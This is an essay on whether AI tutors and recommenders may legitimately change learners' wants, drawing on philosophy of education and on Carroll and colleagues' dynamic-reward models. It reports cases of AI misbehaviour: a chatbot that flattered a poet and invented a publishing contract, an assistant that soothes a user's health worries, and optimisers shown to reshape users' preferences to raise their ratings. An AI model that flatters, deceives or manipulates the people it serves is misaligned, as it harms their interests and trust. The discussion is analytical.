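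The British philosopher Matthew Clayton sets a stricter limit. He compares parents to a state, because children do not choose their parents, can't leave them, and feel the effects of their decisions for life. Liberals think that a state should not use its power to promote one religion or one idea of the good life, and Clayton holds parents to the same rule. Parents may teach a child to treat others justly, which everyone owes to everyone, but they may not enrol her in a faith, even if she will be free to abandon it at 18. Under Feinberg's principle, she would have no complaint as long as she really could leave.

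Clayton's rule would probably allow a tutor to teach Mina maths and make the lessons enjoyable, because the reasons for doing so don't depend on any one idea of how to live. It would forbid a tutor to try to persuade her that the life of the mind is the best life. The obvious objection is that families pass on ideals all the time, over dinner and on the way to church or a football match, and much of the good of family life would be lost if they stopped. Brighouse and Adam Swift have defended parents' freedom to share their enthusiasms as part of a close relationship with their children. This defence doesn't apply to a company, which has no such relationship with Mina.

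All three limits change as she grows. At six, she could not have said what she wanted from arithmetic, and adults had to decide nearly everything. At 15, her own inclinations carry considerable weight under Feinberg's account, while under Gutmann's, adults remain in charge mainly of what she will need later. Under Clayton's, she may take up an ideal she has chosen for herself, so a tutor could help her become a serious mathematician if she asked. At 18 she will be in the electrician's position, and a tutor may check that she understands her choice but may not make it for her.

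### Who may set a tutor's aims

These arguments give authority to parents, schools and democratic states. A company that makes an AI tutor is none of these, so someone else must have delegated any authority it has over Mina's wants. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a father could delegate part of his authority to his child's tutor or schoolmaster, but only as much as the job required.

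Blackstone's rule still works reasonably well. Parents who hire a maths tutor expect her to insist on practice and would be pleased if their daughter picked up some of the tutor's enthusiasm. But they have not hired her to convert the girl to the tutor's religion or make her crave the tutor's praise. Similarly, a school that adopts an AI tutor for algebra lends it the authority to teach algebra, with whatever firmness and encouragement that takes, but does not authorise the company to decide what pupils should care about.

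Parents and schools can delegate authority to a tutor only for aims they know about. They can learn much about a human tutor's aims by talking to her or listening from the next room. An AI tutor's aims lie in its instructions and its reward, which few parents will ever see. OpenAI did say publicly that study mode should foster curiosity, and a school that has read this can accept that aim or choose another product. But if a school agreed to use a tutor in September and the company quietly began to reward the tutor for return visits in February, the school's agreement would not cover the change. Delegation therefore requires the company to disclose what it rewards and to ask for agreement again when that changes, and the school must be able to withdraw.

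Parents cannot give a tutor authority that they do not have themselves. If Clayton is right, Mina's parents have no right to raise her in a faith, so they have no right to ask a tutor to do it for them. In her later work, Gutmann divided authority over education among parents, citizens and professional teachers. On that view, a company could propose aims for a tutor, but it would need approval from more than one of these groups.

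People trust parents with so much power partly because most parents want their children to do well. A company that makes an AI tutor may want that too, but it also wants customers. Having both motives does not disqualify the company, since a human tutor also hopes the family will hire her again. But the two aims can conflict, for instance when Mina has learned what she needed and would do better to close the app. A school would need evidence of what the AI tutor does in such cases, because the company's good intentions are not enough.

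Dworkin proposed two rules for lawmakers who want to restrict adults for their own good. They must meet a heavy burden of proof, and they must use the least restrictive means that works, even when it costs more. Children need more protection from their own choices than adults do, so the rules can't apply to a tutor unchanged. But a company that sets defaults for millions of pupils has a reach like a legislature's, and similar rules seem reasonable for it. Before making a tutor refuse to give solutions, the company would have to show that refusing helps students learn. It would also have to try gentler methods first, such as explaining the reason and offering a hint.

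Kanwal and Tran propose standards for the influence itself. They would accept an AI system's effect on people's preferences if, among other conditions, people endorse the result on reflection, the change rests on sound knowledge, and there are safeguards against manipulation. A parent could reasonably ask for all of this. But the standards don't specify who decides whether a tutor meets them, and a company that judged its own tutor would again be claiming to know better. Locke thought that the few people who had really examined their own opinions would be least inclined to impose them on others.

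Suppose Mina's school and parents have read the company's disclosures and agree to a tutor that tries to interest her in maths. Their agreement would be enough if she were six. At 15 she can understand the tutor's aim as well as they can, so someone should tell her about it. She would still have to do the quadratics, but she should be able to refuse the attempts to interest her in maths.

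## The view that the change must be the learner's own work

If Mina does not refuse, and she cares about maths by the summer, someone could still ask whose doing that was. On a third view, a change in what a person wants is legitimate when it is largely her own work. Parents and teachers may help, as they have helped most people who love a subject, but she must do the work of coming to care about it herself. Agnes Callard, the view's best-known defender, objects to treating students as consumers, and also to treating them as children whose teachers know what is good for them. She thinks the second approach suits a primary school, but that teenagers begin to outgrow it and that by university it is disrespectful.

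Callard gave the interviewer Richard Marshall two reasons for thinking that people must help form their own values. Our values are the core of who we are, so if outside forces produced them, we would have no say in the most important thing about ourselves. The idea that outside forces produce our values also doesn't match how growing up feels to many people, who remember searching for something to care about and finding it hard work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* quotes Akhlaghi, who argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose an experience in order to discover who they will become.

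### Bill and classical music

According to Callard, a change is a person's own work if she makes it because she sees a reason to be different. A man changes himself if he gives up meat because he thinks eating it is wrong, but not if he gives it up because the shops have run out.

People can change themselves to serve a value they already have, which Callard calls self-cultivation. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, where nearly every dish contained meat. She valued being a good guest and decided that refusing meat made her a bad one, so she set out to eat it and to enjoy it. She knew before she started what she would gain from the change.

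Aspiration, in her sense, is the work of acquiring a value that someone does not yet fully grasp. Her example is Bill, who has never much liked classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect any of this to relax him or impress his colleagues, and it takes time and money from things he already enjoys. If a friend asks why he bothers, he can say that music is worth loving for its own sake, but he will sound hollow because he does not love it yet.

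Callard had done something similar when she began a doctorate in classics. She could have said then only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see the point of this work as she did it. She later left classics for philosophy.

A tutor can help with self-cultivation by finding out what the learner wants and checking whether she is getting it. The tutor can't help Bill this way, because he is trying to acquire the standard he would use to judge the result.

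### What a proleptic reason asks of a teacher

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, calls the kind of reason Bill acts on "proleptic". A person has a proleptic reason to pursue something when she cannot yet fully see its value, knows this, and wants to appreciate it better. The reason has a near side, which appeals to the person she is now, and a distant side, which belongs to the person she is trying to become. For a student listening to a symphony the night before class, the near side may be that she wants a good grade, while the distant side is the value of the music, which she will see properly only later.

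The distant side affects what the learner would accept. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of two music students, whom he names Brad and Jane. Both want good grades. Brad would happily take one without coming to understand music, but Jane would reject any way of getting the grade that brought her no closer to appreciating music. On an ordinary evening, when Jane may even have to promise herself chocolate to get through another ten minutes, the two might be hard to tell apart unless someone offered them both a shortcut.

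A teacher can therefore use the near side, such as a grade or a deadline, as long as she does not mistake it for the whole. She can't supply the distant side by telling students that the slow movement is beautiful. Callard says the teacher's job is to be a "supportive environment" in which students are likely to find what they cannot yet say they are looking for.

The best teacher Callard ever had would stare at her intently while she spoke and then often reply, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, thinking she had nothing left to say, and then find that she had more. She writes that she would not be who she is without this teacher, but that the teacher did not make her who she is, because the next sentence was always Callard's own thought.

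An AI tutor could easily give the same reply, and Mina would have to think of the next sentence whoever asked for it. But Callard mainly remembers being listened to. Once her teacher knew a book too well to be curious about what other people would say, she stopped teaching it. Students may try less hard if they believe the listener has nothing to learn from them.

People who are still learning to value something are also easy to mislead, because they depend on others to tell them whether they are getting it right. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems at length. Over some months, it promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a real address to sign it with an agent. It had made up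 both the contract and the appointment. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Even without the false contract, the praise would have done little for him as a poet, because it gave him no way to tell his good poems from his bad ones.

### Old Person and New Person

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can rationally choose to acquire a new value. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that the standard theory of rational choice applies only to medium-sized decisions. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) illustrates her point with grocery shopping. We can weigh prices against tastes when we plan the week's groceries, but we have no reason to pick one of several identical boxes of corn flakes over another. A big decision, such as whether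 to have a child, may change the beliefs and desires we would use to weigh our options.

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He finally had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. He seemed to approve of the preferences he now had, though he had not wanted them before he became a father. She thought it unclear whether he had chosen rightly, because it was unclear whether to judge the choice by his old preferences or his new ones.

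The American philosopher L. A. Paul adds that nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, so the man could not have worked out how much he would value it. She suggests that he instead ask whether he wants to discover what that life is like and who he would become in it.

Callard replies that there is usually no single leap from the old self to the new one. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason reports her point that people who become parents first imagine having children, read about it and watch how children behave. The moment when they say "let's go for it" falls in the middle of a longer process. Likewise, Bill only has to decide whether to go to the next concert, rather than choose between his old life and the life of a music lover, and by then he understands a little more than he did at the last one. Callard also objects that Paul's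 wish to discover gives a person no reason to discover one thing rather than another, whereas Bill is trying to appreciate music in particular.

Ullmann-Margalit recommended small steps too, though she thought they made a big decision reasonable rather than rational. For example, a couple can live together before they marry, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way back. Small steps suit most school subjects, which students learn a little at a time. But small steps alone don't make a change legitimate, because Mina's streak also grew one day at a time. Each of Bill's steps, unlike hers, teaches him something about music that he can use to decide whether to go on.

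A university student may take many such steps without expecting them to change her. In *Transformative Education*, Paul and Quiggin (2020) describe a successful university education as a conceptual revolution in one person. The student learns to think critically, replaces some of her old concepts and discovers new intellectual frameworks. If her understanding changes deeply enough, she also changes as a person. For example, an economics student may start by learning what a price is and later change her political views.

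Such a transformation is not always welcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morton points out that students may arrive at an elite university with no wish to protect the elite's position and leave as members of the elite, with an interest in protecting it. They probably did not aim at this change, and many may not have noticed it.

### Doubts about the new kind of reason

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values, but he doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do so. He once hated running and spent every run wanting to stop. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he deliberately kept at it until he enjoyed it. As running got easier, he began to notice and enjoy new things about it, such as his control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. He thinks he had enough ordinary reasons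 to run at each stage, and that these reasons simply changed and multiplied.

He also rejects the idea that a single reason with two sides explains years of effort. A medical student's training consists of many separate acts, and "to become a doctor" doesn't explain why she is giving this injection to this patient. He doesn't find it mysterious that two reasons can combine, since a good athlete wants to face opponents who might beat him and also wants to win. Jane has only a vague idea of what she is after, but most people understand their goals only in part. She can at least say that music seems valuable to her, or point to people she respects who love it.

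Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard leaves out desire. The music student in Callard's example respects music but doesn't seem to enjoy any of it. Wolfson thinks that a learner who partly grasps something already has some acquaintance with it, and that this motivates her to continue. He also suspects that people seldom acquire values as independent of their old ones as Callard's theory requires, and he questions whether children can aspire in her sense at all.

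These objections are strong against the theory of proleptic reasons, but they hardly weaken the view that a legitimate change is the learner's own work. Katsafanas made himself a runner just as Bill made himself a listener. If Katsafanas is right, a good tutor's task is easier to describe. The tutor should look for something in maths that Mina already likes, perhaps catching other people's mistakes, and let her find more to like as she improves. His argument blurs the distinction between self-cultivation and aspiration, but the view does not need that distinction as long as there is still one between people who change themselves and people whom others change.

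### Three jazz listeners

Another reason Callard's theory is hard to use as a test of legitimacy is that she thinks people can aspire only to things that really are valuable. If a man studied astrology every night as patiently as Bill, she would have to deny that he was aspiring unless astrology is worth caring about. So two people could agree on every detail of how a student had changed and still disagree about whether she had aspired.

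Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, proposes a test based only on the process of change. The test depends on how far the person determined the change herself and how far she could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening. Ammann illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel fell asleep at a jazz concert a friend took him to, but he suspected he was missing something. He spent several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggled to concentrate, and he could have given up at any time, but he gradually came to love the music.

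Elsa joined a cult that reveres jazz. It uses psychological techniques and drugs to make all its members love jazz, and it succeeded with her. She may have chosen freely to go to the first few meetings, but after that the cult exploited her weaknesses and left her little control.

Finley had no opinion of jazz until a video platform's recommender system began showing them a lot of videos about it. Within a few weeks, Finley was obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

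Ammann judges Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and places Finley's in between. Finley had no inkling to begin with, the recommender probably served the company's income more than Finley's tastes, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann offers the test as a starting point, allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and says she still has to try the test on cases from parenting and education.

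The two parts of the test can conflict. One commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous, and Ammann saw the appeal of the example. A student might pay for a year of violin lessons in advance so that she can't quit partway through. She would have less power to stop, but she would have chosen this, and it seems right to give that choice more weight.

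Researchers who study AI systems already have to draw a similar line. *Who's in Charge* (2026) sorts real conversations with an AI model, partly by whether the model distorted the user's value judgements. It does not count a conversation as distortion if the user came to her own conclusions, if the model helped her put into words a value she already held, or if her values shifted because the model corrected a factual mistake. It also excludes "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption", a distinction that a tutor's designer would need explained.

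### Compulsory lessons

Joe is 12, and his school makes every pupil take Latin for two years. He can't slow, stop or redirect the lessons. If we apply Ammann's test to the lessons themselves, Joe is closer to Elsa than to Daniel, and so is nearly every child at school.

But the school compels Joe to attend and do the work, not to like Latin. He can pass the exam and never open a Latin book again. He can also tell his friends, and even his teacher, that the whole thing is pointless. Elsa's cult targeted this freedom. The test makes more sense if we apply it to Joe's power over what he comes to care about. Ordinary lessons leave him most of that power, so the test allows them even when they are compulsory. It rules out grading enthusiasm, which would take away much of that power by making pupils profess a love of Latin to pass.

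This test is less helpful with small children. A six-year-old determines very little of her upbringing, and Ammann does not specify how much self-direction is enough. We could amend the test so that a process passes if it leaves a child better able to direct later changes. Learning to read would pass easily, because a reader can find out about lives unlike her parents'. But the amended test would be close to Feinberg's open future, and it would permit a great deal of drilling that the child had no say in. Adults need some other justification for what they do with children this young, and Callard seems to accept this when she leaves primary schools to parents and teachers.

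### A pupil with no inkling

Before his first lesson, Joe had no idea that anyone enjoyed Latin. Ammann counted the lack of an inkling against Finley's change. But if learners needed an inkling from the start, nobody could legitimately come to love a subject they had never heard of.

Callard has the same difficulty. In *Aspiration*, she wrote that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is not aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. Yet many of Callard's students had not heard of philosophy before college, and she believes they can still aspire. Her explanation is that a university offers almost every subject to people who are not yet expert in any of them, and lets them change direction. She moved from physics to classics as an undergraduate and did not feel she was starting her education again.

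Joe's school doesn't give him that freedom. A better answer for him is that a teacher may supply the inkling, but Joe has to do the rest himself. Suppose that in the second term his teacher shows the class some graffiti from the walls of Pompeii, mostly insults and election slogans, and Joe wants to know what the others say. From then on, he is roughly in Daniel's position, and we can apply the test by asking whether he follows his own questions and is free to lose interest again.

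This answer also makes Finley's change look somewhat better than Ammann suggests. Although the recommender supplied the inkling, Finley chose to go to the concerts and read the books. But the recommender kept suggesting jazz long after Finley had the inkling, so it is hard to tell whether they were exploring the music or following the feed. If the interest lasted through a month away from the platform, that would be some evidence that it had become Finley's own.

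Giving a pupil choices doesn't guarantee that the change is his own work. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing a thing often makes people value it more, especially when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Joe's opinion of Latin was weak. A designer who wanted him to like it could have a tutor ask him every day which of two Latin exercises he would prefer. Joe would make every choice himself, but the designer would have arranged for the choices to change him.

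The test also doesn't settle which inklings to offer. Joe's teacher could have shown the class a poem or a chess problem instead, and an AI tutor may make such choices for millions of pupils. The first glimpse of a subject is never the learner's own work, so on this view parents and schools must choose it, within whatever limits apply to their authority.

### Mina's three tutors

Mina has less control over the tutor with the streak than her freedom to close it suggests, because the counter makes stopping harder each day. If asked why she opened the app on Saturday, she would mention the counter and probably not maths. If the app offered her day 141 without any problems to solve, she would probably accept, as Brad would accept the grade. The change fails both parts of the test, because the new want has little to do with maths and she neither set out to acquire it nor finds it easy to drop.

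Using a streak counter can pass the test. A woman of 30 who hopes to love the piano, and who knows she will skip her scales, might start a streak herself and turn it off once she no longer needs it. She would be using it as Jane uses chocolate. But Mina didn't ask for her counter, and the company gains if she keeps needing it.

The guiding tutor does much better. Mina did not set out to like maths, so she did not begin as Daniel did. But she works out the solutions herself and can say what she enjoys about it. If she then tries a harder equation that nobody set, the change from that evening on is largely her own work, provided she can turn down further attempts to interest her.

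A change can be a learner's own even if a tutor's skilful hints helped her a great deal. Callard does think that people deserve less credit when their surroundings helped them more. If two children come to love the same piece of music, the one with talent, leisure and a musical family is likely to be less responsible for it than the one who had to struggle. But that doesn't make the first child's love of music less legitimate, and it doesn't mean a tutor should teach badly so that its pupils can take more of the credit.

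Ammann's test gives no clear answer if the guiding tutor becomes very good at predicting how Mina will respond. It might choose each problem because it was the one most likely, at that moment, to make her enjoy maths. She would still do the work and could still stop, but the tutor would have determined much of her path. Good teachers do this too, with less precision. The test takes into account both Mina's part and the tutor's, but it includes no way to weigh one against the other.

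The tutor that gives answers leaves Mina the most control over each conversation, because she decides when to ask and when to stop. It is plausible, though researchers have not shown, that she would gradually stop wanting to try a problem first. She would not have chosen that change, even though she chose to ask for each answer. Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting, and contrasted it with opting, in which a person faces a big decision as her own. Ji argues that AI systems can move people towards drifting while keeping the outward signs of opting. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should also not prevent legitimate changes, and a girl who copies every answer may never find out whether she likes maths. But Mina still has her lessons at school, and the test does not specify how many chances to acquire a new interest a tutor must give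 her.

Mina could stop drifting at any time, but only if she noticed it. A tutor could help by telling her that in September she tried most problems before asking for the answer, and in March she tried almost none. She might not care, but if she carried on, she would at least know what she was choosing.

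## The view that the learner's approval decides, and the problem of when to ask

Suppose the tutor does tell Mina how her habits have changed since September, and she replies that she is happy with the change. On a fourth view, her reply settles the matter, because a change in what a learner wants is legitimate if she approves of it. Nobody then has to show that proofs are better than quiz apps, or measure how much of the change was her own work. The decision belongs to the person who has to live with the new want. But Mina may answer differently in September than in June, and the tutor may have caused the difference.

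### Thanks that come later

Dworkin saw a parent's strictness as a wager that the child would later welcome it, even if she didn't at the time. He called this later agreement "future-oriented consent". The idea suits schooling, since a child can't approve in advance of something she doesn't yet understand. A woman who plays in a string quartet at 30 may be glad that her mother made her practise scales at eight, when she would rather have watched television.

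The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies a similar test to adults. He and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without taking any option away. A tutor that listed its guided mode above its answer mode would be nudging. Sunstein (2024) says that many nudges aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and he treats that judgement as a good but imperfect test of their welfare.

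In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) bases the test on what the person would say afterwards if she had all the time and evidence she needed and reasoned without mistakes. He adds that we should ask whether she is glad that someone nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of her choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Mina could likewise be glad that she enjoys equations and still resent a tutor that set out to make her enjoy them.

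*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) makes the fullest case for consent after the event. Chwang holds that people consent to what someone did when they don't mind it and give up any claim against that person for it. He separates this from gratitude with a story about a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river, when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner is glad of how things turned out, but he hasn't consented, because he can still demand payment for his soaked belongings. Similarly, a former pupil may be grateful for her Latin without having consented to the way her school taught it.

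Chwang's main argument is that the usual objections to later consent apply equally to earlier consent, which everyone accepts. People remember school too fondly, but they also agree to things in advance out of wishful thinking. A person may change her mind several times before the event as well as after it. In either case, the opinion that counts most may be one she gave when she was calm and sober, whether or not it was her latest. If Mina praises her tutor at five to midnight, when her streak is about to lapse, that should count for less than what she says on a quiet Sunday.

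### Approval that the influence produced

A fox in a fable cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to question whether satisfying people's wants can be the measure of justice. By that measure, a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing when others keep them from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them. Elster calls a want that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference.

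Similarly, a boy who fails algebra twice may decide that he never wanted a job that involves math. If his tutor then sets him only easy arithmetic, he may sincerely rate the lessons highly, but his approval is poor evidence that easy arithmetic is what he needs.

A manipulator changes someone's wants on purpose, whereas nobody set out to change the fox's mind. The better he does it, the more sincerely his victim approves. Elsa, whose cult made her love jazz, would probably say she is glad she joined. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self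 would have been horrified.

One response is to ignore any approval that the influence itself produced. But Chwang points out that ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children later judge them, so hardly any upbringing would pass this test. He concludes that the weight of the approval depends on how it came about. Brainwashing is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and when that happens, her earlier opinion counts for more. This doesn't help with a child who had no earlier opinion, and Chwang leaves others to work out in full which ways of producing approval are acceptable.

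Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives part of such an account. He compares the fox with someone who knows that an option is closed to her and deliberately learns to like what she can have, which Elster calls character planning and considers harmless. Colburn thinks the difference is that the explanation of the fox's new want has to stay hidden from him. If the fox admitted that he called the grapes sour because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on believing it. Colburn doesn't think it is enough that the fox's change was unconscious, since people also get hungry or sleepy without planning to. Mina's streak would probably pass Colburn's test, because the counter is on her screen and she knows why she opens the app.

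These repairs remove much of what made the view attractive. If a learner's approval counts only when it came about in the right way, someone has to decide which ways are right before asking her, which brings back the questions about process that Ammann's test was meant to answer.

### Consent in advance

Asking the learner before the change avoids relying on approval that the tutor manufactured. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later command to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. The sailors may refuse when he begs for release, since he gave the order to guard against that change of mind. Mina could make a similar arrangement one Sunday by asking her tutor to withhold solutions on school nights, however hard she pleads.

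Such arrangements need limits. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Mill thought people judge poorly when they decide irrevocably what will suit them at some distant time, before they have any experience of it. It seems reasonable to hold Mina to a fortnight without solutions, but not to hold her until she is 18 to a promise she made at 15. Dworkin suggests waiting periods for some decisions that are hard to reverse. A tutor could adapt this idea by requiring a day's notice to cancel, so that Mina can end the arrangement, but not on impulse when she is stuck on equation nine at ten at night.

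Odysseus consented to what his sailors would do, and a learner can also consent to a change in what she wants. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two relevant kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film and wishes he didn't. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences should change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), one of the two authors admits to disliking mushrooms and wishing to like them. Someone with that wish might welcome a series of good dinners as the means but refuse hypnosis. Similarly, a student who hopes to enjoy maths one day may be happy for hard problems and a good teacher to bring this about, but not a day counter.

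Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should predict how a film or video would change a user's preferences, and ask her permission before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content in advance. They also propose showing users the preferences the system has inferred, so that someone wrongly listed as liking 1970s musicals can correct it. A tutor could ask Mina in September whether she minds if it tries to interest her in proofs. In November it could show her that it has inferred she likes short problems and praise.

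Advance consent makes the decision depend on the tastes learners start with, though, so some who would have come to love proofs will say no. It also may not prevent manipulation. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then get her permission for everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how hard they would be to shift.

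A person's meta-preference can also be a worse guide than the want they wish to lose. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Friedman doubts that the woman would be more autonomous if she followed that wish and suppressed her reluctance. Similarly, a girl may enjoy physics but wish she didn't because her friends find it odd, and a tutor that followed her meta-preference would help her lose interest. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but a teenager's wish to fit in may be very strong.

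### Asking both before and after

Pettigrew argues that a simple test requiring approval both before and after also fails, though requiring both seems natural if each can mislead on its own. His first case is much like Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father. A government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting, and he is glad of it afterwards. A test that required only his later approval would allow the nudge, but also requiring his approval beforehand would rule it out.

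In Pettigrew's second case, asking twice is not enough. The man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, these values fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so he would approve of the nudge whenever anyone asked. But the nudge would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

Pettigrew's remedy is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. The present self decides for the group and should base the decision on a weighted average of those values. Pettigrew counts a nudge as legitimate only if the option it promotes has the higher average both before and after the nudge. If the man gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

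The man has some freedom in setting the weights. He should normally give every self some weight, and perhaps give more to a self that made sacrifices for him or that the decision will affect greatly. He may give less to a future self he hardly recognises, and none to one whose values he finds morally abhorrent.

Surprisingly, the same method allows the government to nudge the man in the first case after all. He values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but he would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With a weight of 3/4 on his present self and 1/4 on his future self, adopting scores 38 and staying childless scores 12. Any weight above 1/30 on the future parent is enough to put adopting ahead. The more enthusiasm an influence can produce, the less weight the future self needs, so the method favors skilled manipulators.

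Pettigrew has a partial answer for people who have not settled their weights, who must include most 15-year-olds. He would require strong evidence of how they would set those weights. Without that requirement, a government could shape its citizens' ends. He thinks this would be an abuse of power, like party propaganda in schools, even if the citizens endorsed the result. He suggests the same may hold for any actor with great power over a person's life. That could include a company whose tutor a child has to use in every subject.

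A learner's approval can also fail to favor one option over another. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, note that people who make life-changing decisions might be happy whichever option they choose. Joe may end up glad that he took Latin when he would have been just as glad to have taken Spanish, so his school can't use his approval to decide which to teach.

### A model in which the ratings change

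Carroll and colleagues put the problem of when to ask into mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that learns from reward. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change, and the system's own actions can change it. They write it as

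M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations, such as which exercise is on the screen.
- Θ (theta) is the set of states of mind the person can reach, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s while she is in state of mind θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′.
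- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give that step from state of mind θ.

R_θ creates the difficulty because a person can score the same step differently from different states of mind. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which developers add up the scores. From any one state of mind, the best policy has the highest expected total of R_θ over H steps. If no policy is best from every state of mind the person can reach, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

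Their example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories and gives it −100 if it does. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each further one. The original and converted Bobs will therefore always disagree about whether the system should show them. Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable, even with the same mathematics. If Bob were a boy who dreaded poetry, and the recommender a good English teacher, many readers would side with the later self. Because the mathematics is the same in both stories, readers can't use it to decide which self to trust.

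They also prove a result about long horizons for a simple class of these models, in which the person has only two possible states of mind. One action can move her from the first to the second, and she can't go back. The developers score each step by the state she is in at the time. If the highest possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will change her when the horizon is long enough, because the loss from changing her occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step. For example, a change that loses 50 points and then adds two points per session lowers the total score over 20 sessions but raises it over 30.

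A system that plans only one step ahead can also cause trouble. It will choose a misleading headline that gets a click now, whereas a system that plans further ahead may not, because the headline will later lose the reader's trust.

### Eight objectives for Mina's tutor

Suppose that Mina can be in one of three states. In state 1 she wants to finish her homework, in state 2 she wants to understand it, and in state 3 she wants praise. She starts in state 1. In each session, her tutor can give answers, guide her work, or offer praise and streaks. The numbers below are invented ratings that she would give each kind of session in each state.

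| Session | State 1 (finish) | State 2 (understand) | State 3 (praise) | Where it leaves her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 | 2 | 1 | State 1 |
| Guided work | 1 | 8 | 0 | State 2 |
| Praise and streaks | 4 | −3 | 10 | State 3 |
| No tutor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Still in state 1 if she never has a tutor |

Which tutor is better depends on which state's ratings are used, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which are rules about whose ratings should count. In the next table, R(aₜ, θ) is the rating that Mina in state θ would give to session t. θₜ is her state when session t begins, so θ₀ is her state at the start and θ_H her state at the end. The totals are for ten sessions of the same kind.

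| Objective | What the tutor maximises | Answers | Guided work | Praise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ, θ₀) | 50 | 10 | 40 | Answers |
| Myopic reward | R(aₜ, θₜ), for the next session only | 5 | 1 | 4 | Answers |
| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ, given no tutor) × R(aₜ, θ) | 50 | 10 | 40 | Answers |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ, θₜ), if her states develop as they would with no tutor | 50 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Answers |
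| Real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ, θₜ) | 50 | 73 | 94 | Praise |
| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ, θ_H) | 50 | 80 | 100 | Praise |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(aₜ, θ*), here with θ* = state 2 | 20 | 80 | −30 | Guided work |
| ParetoUD | No total: no state may prefer having no tutor | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | No single choice |

Under the first seven rules, no mixture of sessions does better than the choice shown.

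Initial reward scores everything by the wants Mina began with. Carroll and colleagues show that a system with this objective can still have a reason to change the person it serves. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his first ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy. The objective can also lock people into wants they would otherwise have outgrown. This is the danger for Mina, because she has never enjoyed a guided session and the system will always use her low initial rating for it.

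Myopic reward counts only the next session. The tutor gives Mina answers because the reward is 5, compared with 4 for praise. This leaves her in state 1, so the tutor makes the same choice next time.

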